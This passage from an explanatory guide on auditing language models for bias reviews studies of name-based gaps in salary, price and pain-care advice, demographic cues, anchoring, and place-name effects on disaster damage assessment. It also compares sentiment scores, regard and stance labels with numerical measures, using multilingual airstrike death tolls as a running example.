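Salinas and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every reply were independent, as the bicycle results show. The average offer to women is $71, with an interval from $69 to $74. This average combines ten white names, which averaged $81, and ten Black names, which averaged $61. If the 20 names were the independent units, the difference between these two groups alone would widen the interval to about $66 to $76. The published interval is narrower because it counts 2,000 replies as independent.

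The $80 gap between Black and white names is large enough to remain significant under a stricter calculation that allows for variation between names of the same race, but some other gaps may not be. When the prompt gave no further details, GPT-4 suggested offering security guards with white names $315 more than those with Black names. That gap is about five standard errors if every reply is treated as independent. If the true average offers for individual names had a standard deviation of $500 within each race, which is less than 2% of the salary, the gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

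Salinas and colleagues also plotted the average result for each name across all the questions except those on sport. The Black names did worse as a group, and the gap wasn't caused by a few outliers. This is good evidence that the overall pattern isn't limited to particular first names.

The comparison between Black and white names doesn't rule out an effect of the surnames themselves, because every Black first name came with "Washington" and every white one with "Becker". If "Washington" changed GPT-4's answers for some reason other than race, it would change them for all 20 Black names. The comparison between men and women doesn't have this problem, because both groups had the same surnames.

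Five other models, including GPT-4o, showed broadly similar patterns. GPT-4o's race gap on the bicycle was $31 instead of $80. All six models are now outdated, so the audit is mainly useful as evidence of how a name can affect an answer when the prompt gives little other relevant information.

### Salary advice for men and women

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested newer models on advice about negotiating a job offer. The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended prompts in which candidates stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old, and worked in one of three occupations, such as marketing manager. The average recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men, with a standard error of $159.

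Men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation. A sign-flip test that treats each combination as one observation gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.03. The evidence that the gap would appear in other occupations is therefore weaker than the small standard error suggests.

The second experiment was preregistered, with its hypotheses and analysis plan published in advance. It used 80,000 prompts and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

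Each of the four models answered 20,000 prompts, so the pooled gap should be close to a simple average of their gaps. Without Claude, it would fall to about $2,450. The published interval for the pooled gap, $5,547 to $6,092, greatly understates the uncertainty about the gap in a fifth model. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the pooled gap and stress that all four gaps are in the same direction.

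The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. When Born and colleagues asked the models to rank 25 things a candidate could negotiate, remote work and parental leave tended to rank higher for women, while company shares and relocation help tended to rank higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

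The researchers tested whether this pattern matched a stereotype by having 500 US adults rate how strongly they associated each item with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The correlation between these ratings and the models' gender differences was −0.71, so the models tended to rank breadwinner items higher for men and caregiver items higher for women. The second experiment used only names that Americans tend to perceive as white, and both experiments concerned US jobs. The researchers didn't test whether people follow the advice.

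Sorokovikova and colleagues compared salary advice across personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migration status, asking for each salary 30 times per persona. They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, with shares ranging from 21% for GPT-4o Mini to 34% for Mixtral 8x22B. They don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about 20 significant results in 400, so many of the differences must be real for the prompts tested. However, each comparison used only one wording.

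The researchers then combined the characteristics that had received the highest salaries into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This shows that the effects of several cues can add up, but it is weak evidence about typical users because the personas were chosen as extremes.

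### Better ratings but lower pay

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real CVs, with different names, to older models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked three questions in separate conversations: how qualified the candidate was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. One set of names was recognisably male or female, and the other was gender-neutral, with pronouns in brackets after each name.

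Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, and they mostly rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The overall pay gap was small, at less than three cents per dollar. Mistral 7B's recommendations for consulting jobs had the largest gap of any model and industry, at 11 cents.

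The models favoured women on the yes-or-no hiring question but mostly favoured men on pay, so an audit that asked only one of these questions would have missed the difference. Because the models answered the questions in separate conversations, the higher hiring rate for women can't have caused their lower pay.

The study's single score for bias is less informative than these differences. For each pair of genders, Gerszberg and colleagues subtract the p-value of a significance test from 1, then average the results. If two groups don't differ at all, p-values vary evenly between 0 and 1, so the score would be about 0.5 on average, although the researchers expect less biased models to have p-values near 1 and scores near 0. When groups do differ, the score also rises with the number of replies, so with enough replies a difference of a few dollars would score almost as high as one of thousands.

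This makes it hard to interpret their test of two remedies, asking the model for reasons and reminding it to be fair. Neither consistently reduced the score, but asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Audits that found no reliable difference

Doctors in the United States have tended to give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a model trained on medical texts might do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models for this bias, running some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. They varied the patient's race and sex in 56 cases, either stating them or suggesting them with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioid treatment.

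None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a less strict correction, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients, the opposite of the pattern found in humans. For example, when the prompt stated the patient's race, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's.

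The pain ratings also rule out all but very small biases on average. In the 50 cases written by a clinician, every average difference was demonstrably smaller than about a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because in nine of 238 comparisons the results do not rule out a difference of ten percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of replies and another in 93%. The choice of model could therefore affect a patient's treatment much more than any bias the audit might have missed.

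Unlike Young and Matthews, Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their audit of decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Whether a model rated or ranked the applications affected its decisions about as much as the names did.

### Why do the results differ?

Born and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did Young and Matthews. Both models recommended lower salaries for women, but neither showed a reliable difference in pain care, so newer models don't fully explain the difference in results.

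The type of question probably matters more. A description of a broken leg, with the patient's behaviour and heart rate, largely determines how a model rates the pain. In the clinician's cases, the case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each model's ratings. A request for salary advice does less to determine the answer, and Born and colleagues deliberately gave the models little information about the candidates in their first experiment. GPT-4's bicycle results fit this explanation, since the gap nearly vanished once the prompt specified what the seller was offering.

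A small bias can also go undetected when answers have little room to vary. A model can raise a salary by $500, but Young and Matthews asked for pain ratings in whole numbers, and in their first six cases the models used only two to four different ratings. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of these cases the same rating every time, whoever the patient was. Opioid decisions often had little room to vary too, since nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered an opioid to white men in at least 95% of replies.

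Differences in statistical method explain only some of the contrast. Salary gaps in the second experiment by Born and colleagues ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. Pain ratings in the first experiment by Young and Matthews had a standard deviation of about one point, so equally large differences would be roughly 0.14 to 0.56 points. Their data exclude a difference of 0.56 points, but one of 0.14 would be hard to detect. The interval for DeepSeek's rating of Black men implies a standard error of about 0.04 points, so even without any correction, the study could reliably detect only true differences of about 0.11 points or more.

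Audits that signal race or gender only through names, such as Vohra and Ravikiran's, could also miss a bias if the model doesn't associate the names with race or gender. That can't explain the results on pain care, where stating the patient's race and sex outright didn't reveal a disadvantage either.

### Different cues for the same group

Manuel Tonneau and colleagues compared several cues directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They signalled the user's race in four ways:

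- a note that gave the user's first name
- a note that stated the user's race, usually with their gender
- a question written in African American English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person of that race

Tonneau and colleagues compared answers for Black and white users in each combination of model and topic. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue led to higher numbers or more positive answers for Black users and another led to the reverse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This happened for salary advice in all three models. The results for gender were equally inconsistent.

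They also calculated that, in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, an audit with a single cue would disagree with the direction that most cues indicated. The majority direction isn't necessarily correct, but an auditor who has tested only one cue can't know that others would disagree.

The cues differed in how clearly they signalled race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, 9% to 36% from first names, depending on the list of names, and under 2% from earlier conversations. A small gap between Black and white names may therefore mean that the model treats the two groups alike, or that it rarely inferred race from the names.

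Suppose a model recommends $3,000 less to users it infers are Black, but it infers this from only a third of Black names and never from white ones. The average gap would be $1,000. An auditor can ask the model to guess the user's race in a separate conversation, which helps show whether a small gap comes from a weak cue or a weak bias, though the model's guess may differ from what influences its advice.

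Cues can also influence answers for reasons other than race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet this cue changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. It may have responded to the grammar or the informal style. The comparison was also uneven, because the "white" version was the original question in standard English, which most people wouldn't read as a sign of race.

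Earlier conversations differ in even more ways, including topic, length and reading level, and any of these could cause a gap in the model's answers. Names and explicit labels change less of the prompt, but real users seldom state their race, and a name can also suggest social class or age.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that occur in real use and reporting the result for each. If the salary gap between Black and white users were −$900 with names as the cue, −$200 with labels and +$1,100 with dialect, the average would be zero. Reporting only the average would hide that users who write in dialect get different advice from those who don't.

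### Misleading starting numbers

Cues unrelated to identity can also change answers. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. To test a model for it, a researcher could ask whether an airstrike killed more or fewer than 5 people, then ask for the death toll, and do the same in separate conversations with 500 instead of 5.

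If the average estimates were 15 and 60, the difference between them would be 45, or 9% of the 495 between the starting numbers. This percentage would be 0% for a model that ignored the starting number and 100% for one that copied it.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models for 16 human biases, asking each question 100 times. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Ten of the questions, including the one on anchoring, were about beliefs and had a rational answer.

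Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, so the starting number usually didn't sway its answers. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered only two correctly. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to eight. Larger and newer models generally did better on questions about beliefs, while their preferences, such as between a gamble and a certain gain, became more like people's.

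Bini and colleagues treat each of the 100 calls as a separate participant, although all 100 are one model's answers to the same question. The results therefore reliably show how each model responds to that question, but anchoring could be stronger or weaker with a different topic or starting number.

An audit for anchoring has to use a starting number that carries no information about the answer, because a model would be right to take an informative number into account. For example, a price guide's valuation is good evidence of what to offer for a bicycle, and a patient's own rating is good evidence of their pain.

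### Place names and imagined damage

Place names can mislead models that assess satellite images. Chen and colleagues gave 27 models before-and-after images of areas hit by 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. In some prompts, they also named a place but didn't mention a disaster.

| Place named in the prompt | False reports of damage | Real damage detected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
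| none | 7.4% | 68.5% | 61.1 points |
| the place in the image | 12.6% | 72.7% | 60.1 points |
| a place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% | 52.0 points |

Naming the place in the image increased false reports by 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 7.5). Chen and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the disasters, so it supports a claim about similar disasters and not just these 43. The models also detected slightly more real damage because they reported damage more often, but the last column shows that they became no better at telling damaged areas from intact ones.

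The researchers also asked the models to estimate the share of damaged buildings. The correct answer for images of intact areas is zero, but naming the place raised the average estimate for these images by 3.0 percentage points. The estimates rose in all 27 models, while false reports on the yes-or-no question rose in 24.

The effect was stronger for disasters the model knew more about, with a correlation of 0.55 across the 43 disasters for the ten models whose knowledge the researchers could measure. Adding the disaster's date to the place name raised the rate of false reports to 21.6%. When the prompt included both the place name and the date, the models reported damage in 9.2% of replies about a plain grey image, compared with 0.8% when it included neither.

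Steinert and Kazenwadel similarly suspected that GPT-3.5 confused little-known airstrikes with more famous ones. Chen and colleagues have more direct evidence for such a mechanism, because they changed only the place name and measured the models' knowledge of each disaster.

The error can affect decisions as well as descriptions. In a simulation, models had to send a single rescue team to either a damaged site or an intact one. One site had the name of a place known for a disaster, and the other had an unremarkable name. Models chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name than when the damaged site did.

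### When does a gap count as a bias?

The meaning of a gap between two answers varies across these studies, depending on whether the question has a true answer and whether the cue gives the model relevant information.

| Question | Is there a true answer? | Is the cue relevant? | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people did this airstrike kill? (asked in two languages) | yes | no | an error in at least one language |
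| What share of the buildings in this image is damaged? (with and without a place name) | yes | no, if the image is clear | an error in at least one version |
| What is this seller's house worth? (only the name is known) | yes, for a real house | possibly | a guess based on group averages, which may be accurate or not |
| What salary should I ask for? (same job and qualifications) | no | no | unequal advice |

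In the first two cases, the gap is an error whatever one thinks about fairness. The third case is harder to judge because, if sellers in one group own more expensive houses on average, a model that knows only a name could make its estimates more accurate by using that fact. But it would also systematically suggest lower offers to the other group, including to people whose houses are just as valuable. Once the prompt gives the house's size, location and market value, the name adds hardly any relevant information, so accuracy no longer justifies the gap.

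Salinas and colleagues relate their findings to two concepts in US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without a sound justification. An audit that changes only names doesn't show directly that a model responds to race, so they regard their results as possible evidence of disparate impact. Whether a gap is justified is a separate question. In their example, a model recommends safer investments to groups that are poorer on average, which some people might defend as suitable advice and others might consider patronising.

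Born and colleagues discuss a similar defence of the salary advice. Women may on average value flexible hours more than men do, so a model that recommends asking for them could be predicting what its users want. They reply that the users had said nothing about their wishes. Economists call it statistical discrimination to apply a group average to such a person, even if the average is correct. Women's preferences may also partly reflect the careers open to them, and advice based on these preferences could help keep things as they are. The objection wouldn't apply if a user had asked for flexible hours, since the model would then be following that person's own wishes.

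Tonneau and colleagues avoid much of this dispute through their choice of questions. Their salary prompts specify the job, company, location, and the applicant's education and experience. Their medical prompts cover only symptoms for which race and gender shouldn't affect whether someone should see a doctor. They can therefore call any consistent difference between groups a bias.

Even a clear bias in a model's advice doesn't show which answer is better. If a model tells a man to ask for $106,000 and an equally qualified woman to ask for $100,000, the woman's number may be too low, or the man's may be so high that he loses the job offer. The gap shows only that the model treats them differently for no good reason. Raising the woman's number to match the man's, lowering his to match hers, or moving both to $103,000 would remove it.

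Finding the best number would require data on what happens to people who ask for different amounts, and it would still depend on how willing someone is to risk losing the offer. For the same reason, equal answers aren't necessarily good ones. The models that Young and Matthews tested mostly treated patients alike, but they matched the answer of the clinician who wrote the cases anywhere from 5% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The clinician's answer isn't always the only acceptable one, but models that disagree this much can't all be giving good advice.

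## Are numbers a better measure of bias than sentiment scores?

Two replies can give the same death toll while one describes the dead as terrorists and the other as innocent people. A numerical audit would not detect this difference. To detect it, researchers measure the wording, often with a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative a text is.

### How sentiment scoring works

The simplest method uses a list of words with positive or negative values. *A new ANEW* (Nielsen, 2011) describes one such list, AFINN, whose 2,477 words and phrases Nielsen personally scored from −5 to +5. To score a text, a program adds up the values of the listed words and divides by the number of words in the text. The table shows scores for four invented sentences, calculated using the Apache Software Foundation's copy of the list and counting numerals as words.

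| Sentence | Sum | Score per word |
|---|---|---|
| The attack killed 15 civilians and injured 30. | −6 | −0.75 |
| The attack killed 1,500 civilians and injured 3,000. | −6 | −0.75 |
| The tragic attack killed 15 civilians and injured 30. | −8 | −0.89 |
| The attack killed no civilians and injured nobody. | −7 | −0.88 |

The first sentence contains three listed words: "attack" (−1), "killed" (−3) and "injured" (−2). Multiplying the casualties by a hundred doesn't change the score, but adding the word "tragic" (−2) lowers it. The sentence without casualties scores lower than the one with 15 deaths because "no" has a value of −1 and the method ignores what "no" refers to. Some programs, such as VADER, have extra rules for negation.

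Nielsen compared the list with people's ratings of 1,000 tweets, using the average of ten ratings for each tweet. The correlation was 0.56, so the list accounted for about a third of the variation in the average ratings.

Trained classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled as positive or negative. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used one that was 92.7% accurate on a standard test, compared with 69.6% for a simple count of positive and negative words. The advantage was smaller on 100 sentences generated by their own language model, where the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgement, compared with 0.67 for the word count.

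They kept the count of opinion words anyway, because classifiers can be biased themselves. If a classifier gives lower scores to any sentence containing a particular name, an auditor may blame the language model for a gap that the classifier created. A list of opinion words contains no names, so it is less prone to this error.

Researchers can also use a language model as a judge, which lets them ask a more specific question than whether a text is positive, such as whether it supports a policy. But irrelevant information can influence the judge's answer. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude rated one text 0.77 points higher when a label attributed it to a rival model. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model judge rated feedback written by a model higher than people did, and feedback written by teaching assistants lower. Researchers therefore need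 to compare a judge's answers with human answers on a sample of the texts.

### Regard and swapped names

A text can be negative overall without being negative about the person it describes. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure called regard, which is how positively a text makes a group appear. In its example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for a member of a group, the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. AFINN scores this sentence +3 because its word list includes "happy" but not "pimp". It scores "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" −5, although the sentence describes XYZ favorably.

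Sheng and colleagues had older models, including GPT-2, complete phrases such as "The woman worked as". Three people then labelled each of 360 completions for sentiment and regard. The two labels correlated at 0.95 for sentences about a person's reputation but at 0.70 for sentences about jobs, because a job can have low status even if the sentence contains no negative word. VADER's scores correlated less with regard, at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for jobs. The researchers concluded that sentiment scores may understate bias.

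In the same year, Huang and colleagues scored the sentiment of repeated samples. They had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who was an accountant, then did the same with a baker. The continuations about the baker were more positive. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, described in the section on comparing prompts, was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A researcher could choose a cutoff, count every text scoring above it as positive, and compare the shares of positive texts for the two jobs. On this scale, the Wasserstein distance is the average difference between these shares over all possible cutoffs, so it doesn't depend on choosing one.

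A difference in sentiment isn't always a fault. Huang and colleagues also compared countries, and a text about a country at war will contain more negative words than one about a peaceful country, even if both are accurate. When they trained a model to produce similar sentiment for every occupation, the share of its texts that passed their test of relevance to the prompt fell from 17.9% to between 5.9% and 14.5%, depending on the training method and its strength.

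Researchers still use both numbers and sentiment scores. *AccessEval* (2025), an audit of bias against disabled people, evaluates the same replies with VADER sentiment scores, a regard classifier and a language-model judge. The judge rates relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, which sentiment scores don't measure.

### Are numerical answers more robust?

Steinert and Kazenwadel call their method a "more robust quantitative alternative" to sentiment analysis. They didn't test this claim by using both methods on the same two languages, but there are good reasons to think it is partly true.

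A gap of ten deaths means the same to everyone, which makes it easier to interpret than a gap of 0.03 in sentiment score. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found sentiment scores of 0.14 for GPT-4o mini's texts about women and 0.11 for its texts about men. It is unclear whether a reader would notice this difference.

A sentiment score also depends on the scoring method. When Nielsen applied five methods to the same tweets, the correlations between them ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. By contrast, two people who read "15 people were killed" will almost always record the same number, and they can compare it with a documented toll. The number also stays the same in translation, whereas AFINN subtracts three points if the translator writes "killed" and none if the translator writes "martyred".

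The claim is weaker for the step of getting a number from the model, because Steinert and Kazenwadel's results depend on the role and wording they chose to elicit exact death tolls. For many questions, such as whether a court ruling was fair, no wording would help because there is no disputed quantity to ask about.

A correct number can also appear in a slanted text. "15 terrorists were eliminated" and "15 innocent people were murdered" give the same toll. Both also score zero on AFINN, a sentiment word list that contains "murder" but not "murdered" or any of the other words. A sentiment score is therefore not necessarily a good measure of slant.

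### The wording of the airstrike replies

Steinert and Kazenwadel also examined the wording of GPT-3.5's replies. In separate conversations, they asked what had happened in each airstrike and told the model to act as a "helpful advisor". They then counted how often the replies mentioned particular subjects.

The Arabic replies mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, female victims three times as often, and civilian casualties more than twice as often. They mentioned the United Nations 13 times, while the Hebrew replies never did. The word "terrorist" was more than six times as common in the Hebrew replies. In the other conflict, the Kurdish replies mentioned killed children ten times as often as the Turkish ones, but "terrorist" was only 8% more common in the Turkish replies.

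If a model gave identical death tolls in both languages, its answers could still differ in these ways, and a numerical audit would not detect the difference. AFINN would also miss much of it, because its word list contains neither "children" nor "terrorist". Counting mentions of specific subjects is more informative here than adding up positive and negative words.

The counts don't show which language is more accurate. The Hebrew replies may leave out children who died, or the Arabic replies may include deaths that didn't happen. Checking this would require a record of the victims of each attack. Evasive answers could also contribute to the difference between the languages. GPT-3.5 denied attacks more often in Hebrew when asked for a death toll, and a reply that denies an airstrike would be unlikely to mention its victims.

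The counts may also be less certain than they seem. In their chart of the most common words, Steinert and Kazenwadel base the error bars on the square root of each count, which would be about 3.6 for 13 mentions. This is only valid if the mentions are independent, but several could come from one reply, or from many replies about a single airstrike.

A measure of wording also needs a baseline for random variation. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) asked models for feedback on 300 essays, then repeated the same requests and measured how much the meaning of the feedback varied. It used this variation as the baseline for judging the effect of changing the student's gender.

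### More deaths, more negative words

Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's Arabic replies about five Israeli airstrikes with Arabic news articles about the same strikes. They translated both into English and scored their sentiment with four word lists: AFINN, Bing, NRC and Syuzhet. The replies were consistently more negative than the news. The researchers suggest that the model's training data included social media and blogs, which may be more one-sided than professional journalism.

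The evidence for this explanation is weak. Four lists and five airstrikes give 20 comparisons, but only the airstrikes are independent. Even if the replies were more negative for all five, a sign-flip test would give a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. The translations may also have affected the scores, since the researchers used Google's translator for the news and GPT-3.5 in translating the replies. Because they didn't score the Hebrew replies, the analysis can't show a gap in sentiment between the two languages.

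A more basic problem is that a text can be negative because of the events it describes. GPT-3.5's Arabic death tolls were higher than those in the Arabic news. Changing a numeral doesn't affect a word-list score, but a reply about a deadlier attack will probably mention more injuries and destruction. "The attack killed three people" has an AFINN total of −4, and "The attack killed 30 people, injured 80 and destroyed a school" has −9, although it is just as matter-of-fact.

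A difference in reported tolls can create a gap in sentiment without any difference in attitude. Suppose that in both Arabic and Hebrew, replies that report a low toll have an average sentiment of −2 and those that report a high toll average −4. If 70% of the Arabic replies and 30% of the Hebrew ones report a high toll, the overall averages are −3.4 for Arabic and −2.6 for Hebrew. The gap of 0.8 comes entirely from the tolls. An inflated toll is also an error, but a different kind from hostile wording.

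Comparing only replies that report similar tolls would remove this effect. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) uses a similar approach to study how models' feedback on essays changes when the prompt describes the student, for example as unmotivated. Its regression holds the essay's score constant, so weaker essays can't explain harsher wording. Describing the student often had about ten times as large an effect as the student's true characteristics.

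### Attitudes to world leaders

Researchers can also ask a model for its opinion directly. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. The questions came from opinion surveys and covered topics such as approval of the leader's economic policy. The models answered on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted the answers to favourability scores from −1 to +1.

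The table leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta, which refused to answer many questions. The last two columns show how much higher democratic leaders scored than authoritarian ones.

| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic lead, English | Democratic lead, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
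| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin in all eight models. Part of this shift applied to leaders in general. Ministral-8B's average for democratic leaders also rose, from −0.02 to 0.31. The lead of democratic leaders over authoritarian ones is therefore the better measure. It shrank in six models and grew slightly in Gemini and Grok.

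The differences are modest. One step on the four-point scale equals 0.67, so a lead of 0.15 is less than a quarter of a step per question. The researchers asked each question only once, at temperature zero, but averaging over many questions and leaders reduces the noise.

The favourability score is also a numerical answer, but no record gives the correct score for a president. It can reveal a difference in attitude between the two languages that a factual question would miss, because a model may state the date of an election or the size of an economy correctly in both.

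Asking in a different language doesn't always change a model's attitude much. *BiasLab* (2026) tested attitudes to six workplace topics, including gaps in employment, in 12 languages. It asked each question 30 times in each of two opposite framings. The average preference had the same direction in every language, but its strength varied by up to 0.84 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

### Which side a text takes

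A model that must choose from four options may behave differently when it writes a letter or a report. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) studied such writing on 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. They combined each issue with 100 kinds of request and three framings, in both English and Chinese, making 36,000 prompts. Each of four models answered every prompt once, so the study used 300 different prompts per issue and language instead of repeated sampling.

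Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as a refusal or by its stance, from entirely supportive to entirely critical. The researchers had first compared several possible judges with human labels for 500 texts, and Gemini did best, scoring 0.81 out of 1 for accuracy across the six categories. The table shows the results for issues concerning China.

| Model | Supportive, English | Supportive, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
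|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen-3 | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

All four models wrote more favourably about these issues in Chinese. For example, GPT-4o-mini's texts about Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese. A numerical question would not reveal this kind of difference, because two texts can contain the same correct figures and support opposite conclusions.

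Averages for the American issues are harder to interpret because the issues include China and Russia's cooperation against the United States and a Chinese report on American human rights. A text that supports either may well be critical of the United States. Lim and Röttger therefore also analysed issues individually, and found that changing the language affected the models' stance slightly more, on average, than switching between American and Chinese models did. The difference was statistically significant.

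A stance label also avoids one weakness of sentiment scores, which can be positive for a sentence that describes opposition. For example, "The brave senator opposed the law" scores +2 on AFINN because of the word "brave". A judge assigning a stance label can consider what the text supports, but can't recover a fact that the text leaves out.

### Do numbers and wording agree?

The airstrike study can't show whether high death tolls and negative wording occur in the same replies, because it measured them in separate conversations. Some research outside conflict reporting has compared numbers and wording more directly.

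*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) had a model write 345 survey responses, each meant to express a particular rating. The model then rated its own texts, and a separate method inferred a rating from their meaning. The two sets of ratings differed significantly.

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation of the errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own number | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
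| Rating inferred from the text | +0.08 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The typical error combines the other two columns, using the formula from the section on spread and accuracy. For example, √(0.23² + 0.46²) is 0.51. The model's own numbers were systematically too low but varied less, so a single one was usually closer to the intended rating than a single inferred rating was. The inferred ratings were better for estimating an average over many texts, because their errors mostly cancelled out.

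Grades and feedback can also diverge. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared how human instructors and language models assessed university students. The instructors' comments became more positive as grades rose, and about a third of their comments were negative. More than 80% of the models' comments were positive, and their tone barely changed with the grade. If a model gave one group of students lower grades, an auditor who measured only sentiment might miss the difference because the comments would still be friendly.

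An auditor could settle the question for airstrikes by asking what happened and recording the death toll in each reply, whether the reply mentions children, and whether it defends or condemns the attack. Comparing the wording of replies with similar tolls would show whether the language of the question affects more than the reported death toll.

### Which measure suits which question

| What the auditor wants to know | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
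|---|---|---|
| Do users receive the same facts? | a numerical question with a documented answer | misses slanted wording |
| Do users receive the same price or salary advice? | a numerical question without a true answer | can't show which answer is better |
| Does the model leave out certain subjects? | counts of specific mentions | requires choosing the subjects in advance |
| How positive or negative is the wording? | a sentiment score | mixes attitude with the events described |
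| How does a text portray a group? | regard | automatic classifiers can mislabel texts |
| How does the model rate a person or policy? | survey questions with fixed options | may not match how the model writes |
| Which side does a text take? | stance labels, checked by people | depends on the judge and how the issue is worded |

For airstrikes, a numerical question is the best place to start, because researchers can compare the answers with documented tolls. Stance labels are more useful for a subject such as censorship, where people mainly disagree about whether a policy is justified. Sentiment scoring takes so little compute that auditors can apply it to every reply and use large gaps in the scores to choose which replies to read.
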